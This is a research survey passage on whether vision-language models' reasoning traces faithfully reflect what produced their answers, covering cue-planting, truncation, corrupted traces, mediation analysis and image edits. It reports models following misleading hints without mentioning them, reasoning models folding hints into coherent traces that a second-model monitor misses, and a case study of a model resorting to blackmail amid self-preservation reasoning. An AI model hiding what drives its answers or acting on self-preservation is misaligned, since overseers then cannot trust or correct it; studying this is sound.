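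*Sage-Med* (2026), a November study of medical models, also includes newer general-purpose models. On 22 perception benchmarks, eight reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, averaged 48.1%, and 21 other models averaged 47.6%. The two groups contain different models, so comparing matched pairs is more informative. In all four pairs of Qwen3-VL models with the same size and base, the reasoning version was better at medical reasoning and at questions that need knowledge, but worse on two groups of image-understanding benchmarks. The loss from 2025 thus reappears in a newer model family. The results don't show whether false perception steps caused it, because the benchmarks score only answers.

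### Correct answers with unfaithful traces

Stronger models answer more questions correctly, but their traces can still misdescribe the image. *SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 899 questions about where things are in photographs. Each photograph has a scene graph, which lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. A judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each trace with the scene graph and scored the trace's faithfulness separately from the answer.

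Four of the nine models answered at least 79% of the questions correctly but had a shortcut rate above 39%. The shortcut rate measures how often a correct answer comes with reasoning that the judge considers unfaithful. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on 28,350 traces based on scene graphs raised its accuracy from 78.9% to 85.0% and lowered its shortcut rate to 22%, the lowest of the nine.

These rates are much higher than the 15% in *MM-THEBench*, partly because positions are hard to get right. Spatial errors were also the most common type of perception error there, in the one model that Huang and colleagues examined in detail. The judges also work differently. A scene graph doesn't list everything in a photograph, so a judge may reject a true statement that the graph leaves out. But on 198 items with human labels, the judge agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. A second judge,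 GPT-5.6, ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.88.

*SPD-Faith Bench* gives another example of this gap, using pairs of photographs with two to five small differences. GLM-4.5V detected that the photographs differed in 92.5% of pairs, but its traces scored only 58.3% for how well they matched the actual differences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 79.7% and 40.4%. Lv and colleagues call this "seeing but lying", which overstates the evidence. Detecting that something has changed is easier than identifying what, and GLM-4.5V found only 57% of the changed object categories, so many of its false descriptions may be perception errors.

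The term "shortcut" also implies more than a comparison with the image can show. In trace A, the model may have answered "yes" because of the invented dog, or because it had detected the woman but never mentioned her, and the false step would look the same either way.

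## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Finding the false step in trace A doesn't show whether the model answered "yes" because of the invented dog. That depends on the trace's causal faithfulness, meaning how well the reasons it gives match what produced the answer. Scores such as the Unfaithful Perception Rate don't measure this.

Uppaal and colleagues describe two routes to an answer. In one, the model's internal representation of the image and question leads to the reasoning trace, which leads to the answer. In the other, the representation leads directly to the answer, for example through a language prior, and the trace only justifies it. The text can look the same either way, because the model always writes the trace before the answer.

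### True or false, used or unused

A step is used if changing it would change the answer or its probability. Suppose again that someone asks whether the photograph of the woman and the tray shows any living thing, and the model answers "yes".

| Step | True of the image? | Used? | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman stands by the window. | Yes | Yes | The model infers it from this step. |
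| A woman stands by the window. | Yes | No | The prompt mentions that a professor thinks the answer is yes. |
| A dog sits under the chair. | No | Yes | The model infers it from this step. |
| A dog sits under the chair. | No | No | The model had already recognized the woman. |

A hallucination detector that compares text with the image gives both rows about the woman the same score, and likewise both rows about the dog. A more accurate detector would not help, because neither the sentence nor the photograph shows whether the model used a step. Finding that out requires changing something and running the model again.

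### Origins in text-only models

Researchers first developed such tests for text-only language models. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in the prompt, such as worked examples in which the first option was always correct. The cues changed the models' answers, but their stated reasoning didn't mention the cues.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut off each reasoning trace after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. If the answer stops changing after the second of four sentences, the model had probably settled on it by then and wrote the last two sentences to justify it. They also inserted mistakes into traces and replaced whole traces with dots.

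### Planting cues in the text or the image

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) applied the cue test to VLMs. It used 100 questions about which of two objects, each marked with a box, is closer to the camera. Every question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with a cue pointing to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures the effect of the cue.

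The text cues were a hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right arrangement of the objects. When a model changed its answer to the one the cue favored, GPT-4.1 classified the trace as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or not mentioning it. Only traces that relied on the cue counted as faithful.

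Ordinary VLMs and those trained to imitate written reasoning almost never acknowledged the cues in these cases, even when the cues had a large effect. Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, acknowledged cues much more often, but image cues less often than text cues. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. Some of the proprietary models' results are less certain because their full traces weren't available.

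In some traces, the reasoning supported the right answer, but the final answer was different. One trace described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, but its final answer was that the refrigerator was closer. A hallucination detector could mark every description in such a trace as correct, even though the answer contradicts them.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested biases that models learned in training. When classifying birds as water birds or land birds, all the models acknowledged using the background at significant rates. When judging whether celebrities had blond hair, which is more common among the women in that dataset, none acknowledged using gender, though many mentioned it. The researchers suggest that models tend to acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable.

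### Acknowledging a cue and still following it

A model may give the same wrong answer whether or not its reasoning trace mentions a misleading cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour of polygons in 50 scenes where it answered correctly without cues. They then added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong answer. In a second condition, they also added a text hint pointing to the same wrong answer.

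| Misleading cues | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a text hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

The model made more errors with both cues, but far fewer errors went unacknowledged. Of the 49 traces that led to the suggested answer, 35 mentioned only the text hint, so counting any acknowledgement would hide how rarely the traces mentioned the marks. This pattern did not hold on recoloured COCO photographs, where adding the text hint increased both kinds of error in all four models tested.

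Newer models can also follow cues without mentioning them. With both cues present, GPT-6 Luna chose the suggested answer on 19 of 22 questions about artistic style and visual similarity, and mentioned a cue in none of those 19 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose the suggested answer on 20 of 42 polygon questions and mentioned a cue in all 20. The tasks differ, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

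### Incomplete or unfaithful

A trace that leaves out a cue may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one, since no short text can list every influence on an answer. They separate the two routes with mediation analysis. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the suggested answer given prompt x and trace c, and let x′ be the prompt with a hint and c′ the trace that the model writes for it:

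- **Direct effect** = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)
- **Indirect effect**, through the trace = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Suppose a model is asked whether a photograph shows a pet, and a hint says "yes". With the ordinary prompt and trace, "yes" has a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old trace raises it to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Removing the hint but using the trace written with it, which mentions a dog but not the hint, gives 35%, an indirect effect of 25 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a hallucinated step can influence the answer even when the trace doesn't mention the hint that led to it.

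In tests on text-only models, Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint attributed to a professor had a clear indirect effect on the answer, through the trace, even when the trace didn't mention the hint. Sampling more traces made a mention of this hint more likely, and for one model the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it was close to 90%. More samples hardly raised the chance for hints hidden in metadata or formatting. Someone who audits a single trace that omits the hint still doesn't learn about it, whether the trace is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

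### Cutting and corrupting VLM traces

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues, 2026) applied the truncation test to 18 VLMs. The models often favoured their final answer before the trace began or within its first few steps. On mathematical problems with diagrams, later steps steadily improved the accuracy of Qwen3-VL models trained to reason but barely changed that of the ordinary versions. On school science questions, accuracy was high with little or no reasoning. The same model may therefore use its trace on hard questions but not on easy ones.

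Some VLMs can zoom in on parts of the image while they reason, which adds image crops to the trace. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models by inserting small mistakes into the text or replacing the crops with crops from the wrong part of the image. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on benchmarks that require finding small details.

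| Model | Benchmark | Mistakes in the text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.1 | −1.1 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | −9.0 | +0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.2 | −1.6 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −3.2 | −0.6 |

All the drops in accuracy from mistakes in the text were statistically significant, but none of the changes from wrong crops was. The models apparently made little use of the crops, even though a trace with crops looks well grounded in the image. However, both models still had the original photograph and may have used it when a crop was useless. Changes in accuracy also understate the effect, because answers that become right cancel out answers that become wrong.

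A large change in the answer can also mislead. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with different texts for it to continue.

| Text supplied before the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 50 |
| Trace written with the cues present | 3 of 50 |
| Trace written without the cues | 30 of 50 |
| Only the answer the model gave without the cues | 38 of 50 |
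| Trace written without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 of 50 |

Replacing the misled trace with a clean one raised the score from 3 to 30. The answer alone raised it more, and the clean trace barely helped without the answer, so the gain may have come from the answer rather than the reasoning. The edited traces contained mostly general remarks about strategy, so a trace with more specific observations might have helped more.

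### When deleting a step changes nothing

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the deleted step. If a trace mentions the woman by the window and later notes that she is alive, deleting either sentence leaves enough to answer the question. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step in a language model's trace rarely had a meaningful effect, even when the step was important. It attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from the remaining steps.

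*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by removing the content of a step rather than just one sentence. The method deletes a sentence, has the model regenerate the rest of the trace, and repeats this until the content no longer reappears. The number of attempts measures the content's resilience, and the method measures the effect on the answer only once the content is gone. In one case study, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether a model resorted to blackmail.

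Balasubramanian and colleagues point out another problem with edited traces, which is that the model may react to text it would not have written itself. Resampling reduces this problem too. But in a VLM, the photograph is a further source of redundancy, because the model can still recognize the woman in it even if every mention of her disappears from the trace. An unchanged answer would then show that the written step was unnecessary, but not that the woman was irrelevant.

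### Altering the image

Researchers can also edit the image to remove what the trace cites. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) extracts visual concepts from a model's explanation, edits them in the image, and checks whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. It found substantial gaps between the stated reasons and the models' behaviour on 120 examples. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, test reasoning about chest X-rays by altering both text and images.

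If editing the woman out of the image changes the answer to "no", her presence in the image affected the answer. The sentence about her in the reasoning trace may not have affected it, because the model writes a new trace for the edited image, and the change could have come from the image directly or through the new trace. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to pair the old trace with the edited image and the new trace with the original image, as in mediation analysis. This differs from the blank-image test of detectors, which keeps the caption fixed to find out what the detector responds to.

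### SPD-Faith Bench

*SPD-Faith Bench* also uses edited images, but it scores descriptions of them. Lv and colleagues made 3,000 pairs of photographs by recolouring, removing or moving objects; 2,000 pairs have one difference and 1,000 have two to five. When a pair has several differences, the model first counts them. A second prompt includes that count and tells the model to find the differences, and GPT-4o compares each one it describes with the known ones.

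GLM-4.5V's score of 58.3% for faithful reasoning is the share of the differences it described that match a real one. The score therefore measures whether the model's descriptions fit the images, not whether they produced its answer. The second prompt may also encourage a model to invent differences, because a model that counted three but can locate only two is still asked to describe a third.

The model scored 92.5% for noticing differences, but it is unclear what this score measures. The main text describes it as how often the model detects that any difference exists, while the appendix defines it as how close the model's claimed number of differences is to the true number. Under the appendix's formulas, the score could never be lower than the share of exactly correct counts, yet it is lower for five of the twelve models. Under either definition, the score does not measure whether the model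 used what it noticed.

Lv and colleagues also ask models whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. These contradictions show that the answers depend on the question's wording, but they don't show which reasons produced the answers.

The paper identifies two kinds of failure from maps of the model's attention:

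- **Perceptual blindness**: the model gives little attention to the changed area and guesses.
- **Perception-reasoning dissociation**: the model attends to the changed area but describes it wrongly. In one example, it attended to food that differed between the pictures and then called the pictures identical.

The paper treats dissociation as evidence that the model detected the difference but still invented a justification. But attention to an area doesn't prove that the model detected what had changed there, so it may still have missed the difference. To test whether the stated reasons produced the answer, researchers would need to change a described difference in the trace and check whether the final answer changes too.

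### What a description check adds to an audit

A false perception step is worth flagging even if the model didn't use it, because it misinforms anyone who reads the trace. If the model did use it, the answer is based on something that isn't in the image. A description check can also narrow down which steps to test by editing, which requires rerunning the model for each change.

False descriptions can also sometimes reveal a hidden influence. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put whole mathematical problems into images and added a misleading hint as text. A second model then read the traces and judged whether the answers relied mainly on the text or the image. This worked better for ordinary VLMs, whose traces contained inconsistencies with the image. Models trained to reason often worked the hint into a longer, coherent trace that looked like visual reasoning. Telling the second model to look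 for a hint made the influence easier to detect in the reasoning models' traces, but in ordinary use nobody knows in advance which cue to look for.

A cue that points to the right answer is even harder to detect from descriptions. In the polygon experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 of 100 questions correctly without cues and 91 when marks on the image pointed to the right answer. At least 41 of those correct answers therefore depended on the marks. In all of these cases, a trace that names the right colour agrees with the image, so an evaluator can tell that the model needed the marks only by asking the question again without them.
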